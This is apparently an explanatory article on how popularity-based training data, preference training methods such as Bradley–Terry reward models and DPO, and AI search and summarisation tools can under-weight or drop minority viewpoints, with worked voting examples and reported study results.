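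Popularity and length both changed in the main experiment, so the researchers also tested them separately on Llama. When posts were chosen by popularity alone, Llama scored 70.7 on reasoning when trained on the ignored posts and 54.1 when trained on the popular ones, a gap of 16.6 points. Length alone produced a gap of 10 points. On long texts, length had the larger effect, with a gap of 16.9 points compared with 13.7 for popularity. Length also had a much larger effect on safety, raising the risk score by 28.6 points compared with 6.4 for popularity.

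The popularity-only test suggests that engagement selects for something harmful besides brevity. But the test doesn't control for other differences between posts. Popular posts may come more often from celebrities, or depend on a picture missing from the training text. Nobody has yet compared popular and ignored posts of the same length, on the same subject and from similar accounts.

Most of the wrong answers came from the model skipping its reasoning, which happened in 84% of its failures after training on short, popular posts. This was also common after training on the control posts, but less so. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own answers didn't help, but criticism from GPT-4o mini did. After six rounds of it, the model skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the original model did.

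More training repaired only part of the damage. The researchers tried training on up to 50,000 sample instructions, which had 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, and separately on up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text. The best repaired model still scored 17.3 points below the original on reasoning and 9 points below it on long texts.

The experiment is a small pilot study on one platform, Twitter/X. Its four main models have at most 8 billion parameters, although Xing and colleagues report that the damage also occurs in larger models. The 1.22 million tokens are roughly a five-millionth of Olmo 3's pretraining text, and the models were trained on them at the end of training, mixed only with other tweets. A developer who adds some popular tweets to trillions of tokens of other text may see no effect.

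The result is also consistent with the success of filters that learned from Reddit votes. Voters on ELI5 choose among explanations, most of which are probably several sentences long, whereas the Twitter experiment used posts deliberately chosen to be a line or two long. Different kinds of text become popular on different sites, so developers can't treat popularity as a general sign of good or bad training text.

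Xing and colleagues didn't measure which opinions the models expressed, or how many. Training on viral tweets could weaken a model's reasoning without reducing the number of viewpoints it presents, or the reverse. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's engagement ranking favoured angry and partisan posts, so some effect on political answers is plausible. Testing for one would require popular and ignored posts about the same disputes, matched for length. Researchers could then train one model on each set, ask both about those disputes, and count the positions and reasons in their answers, as measures of Overton pluralism do.

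## How preference training weights majority and minority answers

Pretraining roughly preserves the proportions of views in a model's training text, but preference training can change them substantially. Each of its three stages can reduce the weight of minority views for a different reason: labelling one of two answers as better, scoring answers with a reward model, and training the model towards high-scoring answers.

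### Upvotes as labels

Paid comparisons are expensive, so some researchers have used judgments that internet users make for free. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, trained reward models on 5.8 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers and 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments before moving on to smaller sets of human judgments. They gave each Stack Exchange answer a score of

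log₂(1 + upvotes),

rounded to the nearest whole number, plus one point if the person who asked the question had accepted it. Answers with a negative vote total got −1. The researchers then paired answers to the same question that had different scores. An answer with 3 upvotes scores 2 and one with 100 scores 7. One with 120 also scores 7, so it can't form a pair with the one that has 100. Acceptance by a single person counts for about as much as doubling the votes.

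The Reddit labels were cruder. The researchers took two comments from the same point in a discussion and labelled the one with more upvotes as better, apparently even if it led by a single vote. In the street thread, the funny comments in favour of B would be labelled better in nearly every pair. Some labels also reflect luck, since early votes and a high position on the page raise a comment's total. Askell and colleagues used only forums they considered high-quality, including r/askscience but also r/changemyview, r/philosophy and r/relationship_advice, where the labels may partly reflect how many voters agreed with a comment.

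Training the reward models on vote labels first let them learn from fewer human judgments. But training on comparisons alone transferred poorly, so the researchers also trained the models to predict the winning text of each pair, which taught them to write like popular comments as well as to prefer them.

Anthropic's 2022 HH-RLHF dataset uses direct comparisons instead of votes. Each conversation with an AI assistant has two possible final replies and a label for the one that a rater preferred. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell explain in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that half the labels mark the more helpful and honest reply, and half mark the more harmless one.

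In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023), Microsoft researchers Rosset, Zheng and colleagues supplemented upvotes with other training signals, starting from 905,000 Stack Exchange posts. A reward model trained only on the upvotes agreed with human judges on 51.1% of answer pairs in one test, barely better than chance and worse than always picking the longer answer (56.7%). Its training data had no off-topic answers, so the researchers added answers to related questions as examples of bad ones. The model's score for ranking Stack Exchange answers then rose from 31.2 to 64.3 out of 100.

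They also added pairs written with a language model's help. In some of these, the model merged the two most upvoted answers, and they ranked the merged answer above answers with fewer votes. This rewards an answer for including more than one perspective, but only perspectives that voters had already ranked highest. Even with all the additions, a model of the same size agreed with the human judges on only 58.1% of pairs.

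### A reward model as a voting rule

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which also ranked the names in the popularity test. An answer with score r has strength e^r, so a rater prefers answer x to answer y with probability

e^(r(x)) / (e^(r(x)) + e^(r(y))) = σ(r(x) − r(y)).

An answer that scores 1 point higher than another should win 73% of their comparisons, and one that scores 2 points higher should win 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

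This formula suits one rater with inconsistent tastes better than it suits a divided group. If A beats B in 70% of comparisons, everyone may slightly prefer A, or 70% of raters may always choose A while the rest always choose B. The labels look the same in both cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a proof that pairwise labels can't reveal the different kinds of rater, and that developers would need rankings of at least three answers.

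Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that when raters differ, a reward model trained with the formula ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer one point each time a voter ranks another answer below it. Their result assumes that developers choose pairs uniformly at random, collect unlimited labels and use a model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

An equation from Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, shows why. Write W(x) for the average share of comparisons that answer x wins against the m answers in the data. At the best fit, every answer satisfies

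W(x) = λr(x) + (1/m) Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)),

where the sum runs over all answers y and λ is a small constant that stops the scores from growing without limit. The right-hand side rises as r(x) rises, and it is the same function for every answer. An answer with a higher win rate must therefore have a higher score. Since the win rate puts answers in the same order as the Borda count, so does the score.

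An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that preference training can amount to a Borda election even when its designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

Suppose 100 raters rank three answers about a town's main street. Answer A argues for closing it, B for closing it with exemptions, and C for leaving it open. Seventy raters prefer A, then B, then C. The other thirty prefer B, then C, then A, because they would rather keep the street open than close it completely. If a first choice earns two points, a second choice one and a last choice none, A gets 140 points, all from the seventy. B gets 70 points from the seventy and 60 from the thirty, or 130. A wins by only 10 points, even though 70 of the 100 raters prefer it to B, because B is nobody's last choice.

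The Borda count also doesn't account for how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. Suppose mentioning the grants makes 80 customers worse off by one unit of value each and the other 20 better off by 20 units each. The mention adds 320 units overall, yet it loses 80% of comparisons.

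No method can reliably correct this from comparisons alone, because they record which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan et al. and Procaccia et al. each prove a version of this limit. Ignoring strength of preference can also be a safeguard, because a method that counted it might let a few people with extreme preferences decide for everyone.

### How a near-copy changes the winner

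The raters now also rank a second answer in favour of leaving the street open. It is almost the same as C but slightly worse, so every rater places it just below C.

| Answer | Points with three answers | Points with the near-copy |
|---|---|---|
| A: close the street | 140 | 210 |
| B: close it with exemptions | 130 | 230 |
| C: leave it open | 30 | 130 |
| Near-copy of C | – | 30 |

With the copy of C added, B wins, although 70 of the 100 raters still prefer A. All 100 raters rank B above the copy, so B gains 100 points. Only 70 rank A above it, so A gains 70. In pretraining, copying a text gives more exposure to the view it expresses, but here copying C helps B.

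Raters can exploit the same weakness. If all seventy of A's supporters falsely marked B as worse than both versions of C, B would fall to 90 points and A would win again, by 210 to C's 200. Lying would be risky, because a few more such false labels elsewhere could make C win, and A's supporters like C less than B.

Near-copies are a practical concern because language models often write the answers that raters compare, and may write many that are alike. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard method is not robust to them. Their alternative gives each answer a weight w, based on a space in which similar texts lie close together. The weight is the share of that space that lies nearer to this answer than to any other answer in the data. Training then minimises

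−Σ w(x)w(y) p(x beats y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) Σ w(x)r(x)²,

where the first sum runs over pairs of answers and p is the share of comparisons that x wins against y.

For instance, answers at three corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a fourth answer appears close to the third, those two have a combined weight of 0.42, and the weights of the other two fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. In the street example, if C and its copy count as half an answer each, the totals return to 140 for A and 130 for B.

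The method guarantees that, however small a change in scores a developer will accept, adding an answer similar enough to an existing one will cause no larger change. This holds if the labels reflect the raters' true win rates for every pair and if raters always feel much the same about similar texts. The second condition may fail in politics, because software can rate opposing columns on the same subject as similar, which is also a problem for leverage sampling. The method could then discount a minority's answer as a near-copy of its opponents'.

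Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on a single request, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard method, romance had the highest average score until the researchers added near-copies, after which art did. With the weighted method, the averages hardly changed. The test stopped at the reward model, so it didn't measure whether the weighted method makes answers worse. The researchers also say they don't know how often near-copies cause problems in real datasets.

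### From scores to answers

A ranking does not determine how often a model gives each answer. That depends on the last step, in which developers adjust the model's policy π, meaning the probability it gives to each possible answer. They usually look for the policy that maximises

Σ π(y)r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The first sum is the average score. The second measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model π_ref, the language model before this step. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement.

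At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. The gain from adding probability must therefore be the same for every answer:

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β = constant.

Solving this for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β),

where ∝ means that the probabilities are in these proportions and add up to one. Direct preference optimisation, the method behind Olmo 3, aims at the same policy, as Raheja and Pochhi explain.

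In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) imagine a survey with four answers on the best way to reduce income inequality. If the reference model gives all four answers the same probability and each answer's score is the logarithm of its share of the population, then under the formula the policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its share raised to the power 1/β.

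| Answer | Share of people | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 55% | 55% | 81% | 99.996% |
| Expand education and training | 20% | 20% | 11% | 0.004% |
| Introduce a universal basic income | 15% | 15% | 6% | 0.0002% |
| Lower taxes on the wealthy | 10% | 10% | 3% | 0.000004% |

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. A fifth of the population favours education, but at a β of 0.1, a user would have to ask about 25,000 times to expect one answer about it.

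Raising β to 1 does not solve the problem, because it gives the reference model more influence. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer answer Y to answer X, but the reference model gives X 90% of the time and Y 10%. At β = 1, the trained model still gives X 86% of the time. At β = 0.1, it gives Y 86% of the time, which overshoots the raters' 60%. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that this bias remains even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the model virtually disregards minority preferences.

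Reference models usually seem to be lopsided. When Xiao and colleagues generated two answers to the same question with Llama-2-7B, the reference model usually assigned nearly all the probability to one of them. They suspect that length is part of the reason, because every extra word lowers the probability of the whole text.

Real training may end before it reaches the policy in the formula, which would make the collapse less severe. A collapse onto one answer also removes only the views that answer omits. If raters like a balanced answer best, the model will give that answer nearly every time, and developers can encourage this by rewarding answers that cover more views.

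### When both distortions combine

The street answers show how the score and the policy interact. This example uses a reference model that gives each answer equal probability, β = 0.1, and Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the 100 raters' preferences. If A and B are the only answers, the trained model gives A 99.98% of the time. Adding C to the comparisons reduces this to 83%, with B at 17%. Also adding the near-copy of C reduces A to 6% and raises B to 94%, although no rater has changed their mind about A and B.

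*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows the same pattern in a real language model. The researchers trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to name its favourite colour, using 2,048 comparisons generated from an imaginary population in which 60% rank the colours blue, red, green and 40% rank them red, green, blue. For every five people, red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2. The trained model said "red" almost every time, although most of the population prefers blue. When the researchers left green out of the comparisons, the model switched to blue.

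### Keeping the raters' proportions

Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching, which removes the reference model and rewards variety instead. It maximises the average of r(y) − log π(y), so the best policy is proportional to exp(r(y)). In the inequality example, the model gives the four answers 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the time. They prove that −log π(y) is essentially the only term of its kind that reproduces the reward model's proportions.

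But the reference model also keeps the language model's text natural. Without it, OPT-1.3B produced unnatural text with a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) above 2,300, compared with about 7 after standard training. The researchers therefore settled for a weaker guarantee, which covers only answers to which the reference model assigns a high enough probability. The guarantee may not cover a view that rarely appears in the pretraining text, because its probability may fall below that threshold.

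In one comparison on Llama-2-7B, the weaker version reduced the mismatch between the language model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57, where 0 is a perfect match. Perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64, and the average answer more than doubled in length. Entropy, the paper's measure of variety, fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so a better match did not clearly produce more varied answers. The mismatch is also measured against the reward model, which may misrepresent the raters.

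Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but separate two effects that β normally controls together. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, uses α to reward variety and β to keep answers close to the reference model. The resulting policy is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α)·exp(r(y)/α).

Setting α equal to β gives standard training. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the scores keep their original proportions and the reference model has only weak influence. In the example with a 90/10 reference model, the trained model gives answer Y 55% of the time, close to the 60% of raters who prefer it.

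The researchers trained Mistral-7B on HH-RLHF and compared Soft Preference Learning with raising the temperature, a setting that makes each word choice more random. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between quality and variety in all nine pairings of three quality measures with three variety measures. High temperatures often produced nonsense, while output from Soft Preference Learning degraded more slowly. In a separate test on hard school mathematics problems, with 128 attempts at each, Soft Preference Learning beat standard training by 10%. On easier problems, standard training did best.

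Quality still fell as variety increased, and the method worked best somewhere between standard training and exact proportions. One possible reason is that some disagreement is noise. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and that much of this was probably random error. Following the majority corrects such errors, but it also suppresses sincere minority views. Developers could apply proportional training only to questions of opinion, and Xiao and colleagues likewise require matching proportions only where there is no single correct answer.

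### Recording disagreement

Distributional preference learning, proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, changes how answers are scored instead of changing the policy. The reward model estimates a distribution of possible scores for each answer. In one version, this is a bell curve with a mean and a variance. An answer that everyone finds fairly good gets a narrow curve, while one that some raters love and others hate gets a wide one, even if both have the same mean.

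The method guarantees no minority a share of the answers. It helps developers detect disagreement, using a measure called r²:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within answers).

A low r² means that something missing from the data, such as who the rater was, strongly affects the labels. In HH-RLHF, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the two together. The method detected the conflict between the two sets of instructions without information about which set each label came from. The test did not involve groups of raters with known political differences.

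A developer can also be cautious by ranking each answer by a score near the bottom of its range. The researchers tried this on prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The standard reward model ranked the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for the best cautious version. Accuracy at picking the more helpful of two ordinary answers fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The researchers did not train a language model with these scores.

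This kind of caution could protect a minority from answers it strongly dislikes. It could equally suppress the minority's own view, because an answer that 15% of raters love and 85% dislike also has a bad score near the bottom of its range of scores.

### Letting pairwise majorities decide

A maximal lottery discards the scores and works directly with majorities. Write M(x, y) for the number of people who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. A lottery is a set of probabilities over the answers. The lottery π is maximal if

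Σ π(x)M(x, y)π′(y) ≥ 0

for every other lottery π′, where the sum runs over all pairs of answers. In other words, no other lottery would beat it on average in head-to-head votes.

If one answer beats every other answer head to head, the lottery gives it 100% of the probability. In the street example that answer is A, with or without the near-copy of C. When majorities form a circle, so that red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, the lottery divides the probability among the three.

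Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback, an existing family of training methods, aims at maximal lotteries. These methods look for a policy whose answers no other policy's answers would beat on average. In the colour experiment, one of them made Gemma say "blue" almost every time, whether or not green was an option. With circular preferences, it made Gemma give each colour about a third of the time, while standard training arbitrarily settled on green. All the answers were single words, so the experiment doesn't show how much the method might worsen longer answers.

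Maximal lotteries fix the problem with near-copies but do not prevent preference collapse. In the inequality example, the minimum wage is the first choice of 55% of people, so it beats every other answer head-to-head. The lottery gives it a probability of 100%, slightly more than standard training does at β = 0.1.

### Which remedy fixes what

The following table shows the methods' results for both examples, using an even reference model. It omits distributional preference learning because that method leaves the choice of policy to the developer.

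| Method | Most popular answer to the inequality question (55% of people) | Street answers with the near-copy of C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, β = 0.1 | 99.996% | A 6%, B 94% |
| Clone-robust weights, β = 0.1 | 99.996% | A 83%, B 17% |
| Preference matching, or Soft Preference Learning with α = 1 | 55% | A 36%, B 48% |
| Maximal lottery | 100% | A 100%, B 0% |

Preference training does not always make a model follow the majority. The standard score can rank answer B first even when 70 of 100 raters prefer answer A. The policy then exaggerates the lead of the highest-scoring answer, whether or not a majority prefers it.

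Fixing one of these distortions leaves the other in place. Clone-robust weights restore A's lead over B but still nearly eliminate the three less popular answers about inequality. Preference matching keeps those answers but still favours B over A, because it reproduces a misleading score. A developer could combine the two methods, since clone-robust weights change the scores and preference matching changes how the model uses them. The tests so far suggest that matching the proportions exactly would lower answer quality somewhat.

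Only the maximal lottery reliably follows the majority, and in both examples it gives everyone else nothing. That suits a town council that has to make one decision about its main street, but is much less suitable for a summary of the debate. For the summary, choosing several answers together would make more sense, so that the thirty supporters of B get about three places in ten.

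## How summaries of a discussion lose views

A model can only summarise the comments it reads, regardless of its training. A view can drop out when a ranking or search tool picks those comments, or later, when the model summarises them.

Suppose all 100 people in the street thread read every comment and upvote the ones that share their view. Each comment then gets 60 votes if it supports A, 25 if it supports B and 15 if it supports C. A's supporters wrote 60 comments, so the ten highest-voted comments all argue for closing the street, and even a perfect summariser that reads those ten will report only that view. Fetching more comments barely helps, because the first one for B is 61st on the list and the first one for C is 111th. Ten comments picked at random would miss C only about once in 500 tries, since C's supporters wrote nearly half the thread.

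Real readers vote less strictly than this, and real products don't simply take the top ten. How many views they lose depends on what they pick instead.

### What Reddit's own search tool picks

Reddit Answers is a search tool that finds relevant Reddit threads and writes a single answer from them, with quotations. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) tested it with 10,000 questions based on real posts from 20 advice forums. They asked each question three times and collected the source threads, which contained 14.68 million comments.

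The typical comment that the tool picked scored higher than about 91% of the comments in its thread, compared with 45% for the typical comment it left out. Picked comments were also posted earlier, a median of 1.2 hours after the original post, compared with 5.9 hours for the rest. Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.53% of those picked.

The tool might favor high-scoring comments without using their scores, because clear, relevant answers attract votes and the tool might pick them for those same qualities. Goyal and colleagues compared comments within the same thread and allowed for length, age and position, and score was still the strongest predictor of selection. An increase of one standard deviation in score was associated with nearly triple the odds of selection. But they couldn't change a comment's score to see what happened, so their results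 don't prove that the tool uses the scores.

The preference isn't always a fault, either. Many questions on advice forums have better and worse answers, and a downvoted comment about a tax deadline may be wrong. But on a question like the street closure, the same preference could remove a whole position.

Scores also seem to matter when the tool chooses threads. Each test question came from a real post, so the researchers could check whether the tool found that post. It found the post for 36% of questions from large forums and 43% of those from small ones, and it found high-scoring posts more often. For questions from small forums, about two thirds of the posts it used came from larger forums. Someone who asks about the town's main street might therefore get an answer based on opinions from people who have never been there.

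Most of the variation between answers came from this search step. For questions from large forums, when two runs of the same question found identical sources, the answers were almost identical 90% of the time. When the sources differed, the answers were almost identical in only one of 8,657 pairs. Using a better model to write the answer would not recover a view that the search step had left out.

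### Popular websites

On the open web, AI search seems to favour popular sources less than ordinary search does. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used 11,500 queries run in December 2025 to compare Google's ordinary results with its AI Overviews (the summaries shown above those results) and its Gemini 2.5 Flash model. The first source was one of the 1,000 most popular websites for 52.7% of queries in ordinary search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. Across all sources, however, the share from these websites was only 1.3 percentage points lower in AI Overviews than in ordinary search.

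Some of the difference comes from publishers blocking crawlers rather than from popularity. The *New York Times* and the BBC, for example, block the crawler that Google uses for Gemini, and Gemini never cited them. But the shift away from popular sites remained after Grossman and colleagues accounted for blocking.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that AI Overviews spread their citations more widely across sites than the first page of ordinary results does. The 100 most-cited sites supplied 57% of the citations, and 7,366 other sites supplied the rest. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that most AI search tools cite less popular sites than ordinary search does. On one measure, however, a GPT-based tool cited more popular sites. Its median source ranked 1,124th in popularity, compared with 2,352nd for ordinary search.

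Drawing on many websites doesn't guarantee a wide range of views, because a thousand small sites can repeat the same argument. Grossman and colleagues also tested 1,000 debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming. A third of the AI Overviews on these questions opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. Some may have given the other side further down, but the opening still matters. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which readers' attitudes moved towards the stance of an AI summary, and moved further when the summary was at the top of the page.

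### When a model picks the posts

A developer could ignore votes and have a language model pick the comments. Social media companies already use models in a similar way to rank feeds. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) tested which posts such models choose when they see only the text, without likes or authors' names.

The researchers tested three models (GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on posts from three platforms (Twitter/X, Bluesky and Reddit) with six instructions, making 54 conditions. In each condition they drew 100 random posts, asked the model for the best ten, and repeated this 100 times. The models therefore made 5,400 selections of ten posts. The paper's figure of 540,000 simulated selections counts the posts shown to the models.

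A classifier scored each post from 0 to 1 for how polarised it was. The table shows the difference between the average score of the chosen posts and the average for all available posts. The last two figures are approximate because they come from the paper's more detailed results.

| Instruction | What the model had to pick | Change in polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial | Posts that would provoke thought or debate | +0.23 |
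| Neutral | No stated aim, just "Rank these posts" | +0.21 |
| Engaging | Posts that would get the most likes, shares and comments | +0.16 |
| Informative | The most informative and educational posts | +0.15 |
| General | Posts of most interest to a general audience | about +0.05 |
| Popular | Posts that would be most popular or go viral | about 0 |

Asking for engaging posts therefore made the selection more polarised, while asking for popular ones hardly did, although the two requests sound alike. Asking for engaging posts also made the selection more negative and more toxic. Average toxicity, on a scale of 0 to 1, rose by 0.14 with Claude, 0.12 with Gemini and 0.03 with GPT-4o mini. Asking for informative posts lowered toxicity with all three models.

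The result for the neutral instruction is the most relevant to summaries, because someone who asks a model to shortlist comments may not think to state an aim. Part of the effect may come from subject matter. With this instruction, the models picked far more posts about news and social issues and far fewer about daily life, and news posts are probably more polarised. The effect could be smaller in a thread about only one street.

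On Twitter/X, the models also favoured left-leaning authors, whose share rose from about 18% of the posts on offer to 27% of those chosen. Right-leaning authors' share fell from 43% to 39% but remained larger, so these averages don't support Pagan and colleagues' claim that the models inverted the political composition of the posts. The leanings are guesses that two other language models made from the profiles and posts of just 279 authors. The preference for the left nearly disappeared when the researchers asked for popular posts.

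These were general tests of feeds, with each post cut to 200 characters, and newer models may behave differently. But they show that removing the votes doesn't make a selection neutral. Ranking comments by civility or quality isn't neutral either, because it can hide legitimate views that people express badly. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, add a rule that guarantees representation to different groups. They found that it brought in more viewpoints and still left room to rank for engagement or quality.

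### From sources to prose

A view can appear in a model's sources and still get little space in its answer. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Answer Bubbles* by splitting AI search answers into single factual statements and testing how well each cited source supported them. In Google's AI Overviews, social media and forum pages supported the answer 22 percentage points less than the average source cited alongside them, while Wikipedia supported it 5 points more. The list of sources under an answer can therefore look more varied than the answer itself.

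The size of that gap is uncertain. The method uses the best-matching passage from each source, which favours long pages because they have more passages to choose from. When Huang and colleagues averaged over passages instead, the penalty for short sources in AI Overviews fell from about 22 points to 1, so the gap for forums might also shrink if forum pages are often short. The method also measures how much of the answer a source supports, not how much of the source appears in the answer. A forum thread could therefore score low even if it supplied one unusual argument that took up a full sentence of the answer.

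Rewriting can also weaken the reasons behind a view. In a comparison of 1,000 questions, Goyal and colleagues found that words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the comments quoted by Reddit Answers but only 0.06% of its answers. When GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 answered the same questions, they also used far fewer of these words than the comments did. A disabled driver might write, "I can't walk from the car park to the chemist", and the summary might say that accessibility is a concern. The summary keeps the position, but the reader can't tell what the problem is or whether one person or thirty raised it.

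### DeliberationBank

To measure only the views lost in writing a summary, researchers need to give a model every opinion and then check how well the summary represents each one. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) does this with a dataset called DeliberationBank, which covers ten questions, five with two opposing sides (such as whether the government should accept more refugees) and five open-ended (such as what people think of tipping). For each question, 300 people in the United States wrote an opinion, for a total of 3,000.

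Five language models then wrote 750 summaries from groups of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion of their own and rated one summary from 1 to 5 on four points:

- how well it reflected their own perspective (representativeness)
- how much useful information it gave
- how balanced it was
- whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

Each rater also compared the summary with a second one. The raters had not written the opinions being summarized, so a rater with an unusual view might give a low rating just because none of the people who had written them shared that view.

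The researchers used 3,600 of these sets of ratings to train an automatic judge called DeliberationJudge. It reads a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts the four ratings on a scale of 0 to 1. Ratings from 1 to 5 become values from 0.25 to 0.75, so one rating point is worth 0.125 and there is room at both ends of the scale for the comparisons.

The judge then scored summaries written by 18 models. Each summary was based on 10 to 300 opinions. Averaged over the four points, GPT-5 mini scored highest, at 0.622, and the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored lowest, at 0.550. These scores correspond to ratings of about 4.0 and 3.4, so even the lowest-scoring model averaged above neutral.

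Scores rose until the models had about 100 opinions to summarise, then levelled off. The researchers conclude that models make poor use of larger sets. Scores may instead have levelled off because the first 100 opinions on a question already contain most of what 300 people will say.

The order of the opinions made no clear difference, even with 1,000 of them in one prompt, although earlier work had suggested it might. *MODS* (2025), which presents a method for summarising documents that disagree, cites evidence that models often ignore text in the middle of long prompts and may disregard documents that contradict what they learned in training. Its method questions each document separately and then combines the replies, so that no document can crowd out the others. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) raises a similar concern that the order of speakers in a debate could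 affect how much of each speech gets into the summary. Parliamentary speeches are much longer than survey answers, so order may still matter there.

### Two definitions of a minority

To study minority opinions more closely, the DeliberationBank researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and how AI had changed people's lives. They defined a minority in two ways.

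The first way to identify the minority was to ask people whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States. Only those who said yes counted as a minority, not those who said no or weren't sure. Summaries represented this self-declared minority less well than the other participants, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

The second definition looks for unusual text. As in leverage score sampling, software gives similar opinions similar lists of numbers. It then sorts the opinions into groups, by their stance on tariffs or by topic for the question about AI. Within each group, it calculates a local outlier factor for every opinion x:

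LOF(x) = average density around the 20 nearest neighbours of x / density around x.

An opinion in an evenly crowded area scores about 1. An opinion whose neighbours are in areas twice as crowded as its own scores 2. The researchers counted roughly the highest-scoring 10% of opinions in each group as minority opinions. On average, summaries represented these opinions less well than the others, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The average gap across all ten original questions was 0.036, and it was similar for every model.

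As a check, they repeated the comparison with randomly chosen groups of the same size, and the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002. Chance therefore doesn't explain the loss, but the loss is modest. A gap of 0.08 is about two thirds of a rating point, and 0.036 is less than a third. Losing every comment in favour of C before the model starts to write would be far worse.

The two definitions mostly identify different people. Those who met both definitions made up 9.0% of those who met either one for tariffs, and 9.6% for AI. The paper's figures imply that about 110 of the 1,000 people in the tariff survey called themselves a minority, that the software flagged 108, and that 18 were in both groups. Two unrelated groups of that size would share about 12 people by chance, so feeling outnumbered is only weakly related to writing something unusual.

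Survey respondents couldn't see what others had written, so they had to guess how unusual their views were. One who claimed to be in a minority was unsure whether tariffs would help and wanted more data, which is a common opinion. The software flagged someone who uses AI to help ferment kombucha and someone who thought tariffs were good for public discussion of race, neither of whom had claimed to be in a minority.

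Neither definition captures minority views in the sense of positions that few people hold. The software compares tariff opinions only with others that take the same stance, so it doesn't flag an opinion just because its stance is rare. In the street thread, it would flag only the one or two of C's fifteen supporters who had odd reasons. The survey question would identify the others only if they knew that most people disagreed with them. The tariff survey recorded everyone's stance, so the researchers could have tested this more directly by comparing how well summaries represented the rarest stance and the most common one.

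A gap also isn't necessarily unfair. A summary of 1,000 opinions about AI can reasonably leave out an off-topic remark about kombucha. Leaving out the only person who explains how a policy affects disabled drivers would be a more serious loss, but both would get the same outlier score. A measure of which viewpoints a summary includes would better distinguish the two cases.

### How far to trust the judge

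All the minority gaps are based on DeliberationJudge's scores, so they are only as reliable as those scores. Its overall correlation with human ratings was about 0.48. General-purpose models did worse as judges, and the best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached only about 0.20 on the same measure. When GPT-5 was given five worked examples before judging, its correlation on representativeness was 0.37, compared with 0.47 for DeliberationJudge.

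A correlation of 0.48 is too low to rely on the judge's rating of whether a summary represents one person. Averages over hundreds of people are more reliable, because random errors largely cancel out. The correlation may also understate the judge's accuracy, since only one person gave each rating and individual ratings are noisy.

Systematic errors, however, don't cancel out. If the judge gives low scores to hesitant or oddly worded opinions whatever the summary says, the same gaps would appear even if the summaries were fair. The random groups can't rule this out, because they contain ordinary opinions. A better check would be to add a sentence to the summary that plainly states the unusual opinion, and see whether the judge's score for it rises to match the scores for other opinions.

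The judge also does poorly on new subjects. When the researchers tested it on two questions it had not trained on, about phones in schools and flexible work, its correlation with human ratings fell to 0.20 for representativeness and 0.05 for informativeness. A version of GPT-4.1 that they trained on the same ratings also got worse on the new questions. This weakness casts less doubt on the minority results, because the tariff and AI questions were among the ten the judge had trained on. But a council couldn't rely on the judge as it stands to check a summary of its street consultation, and would need to ask some of the residents whether the summary represents them.

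## Measuring how many views an answer covers

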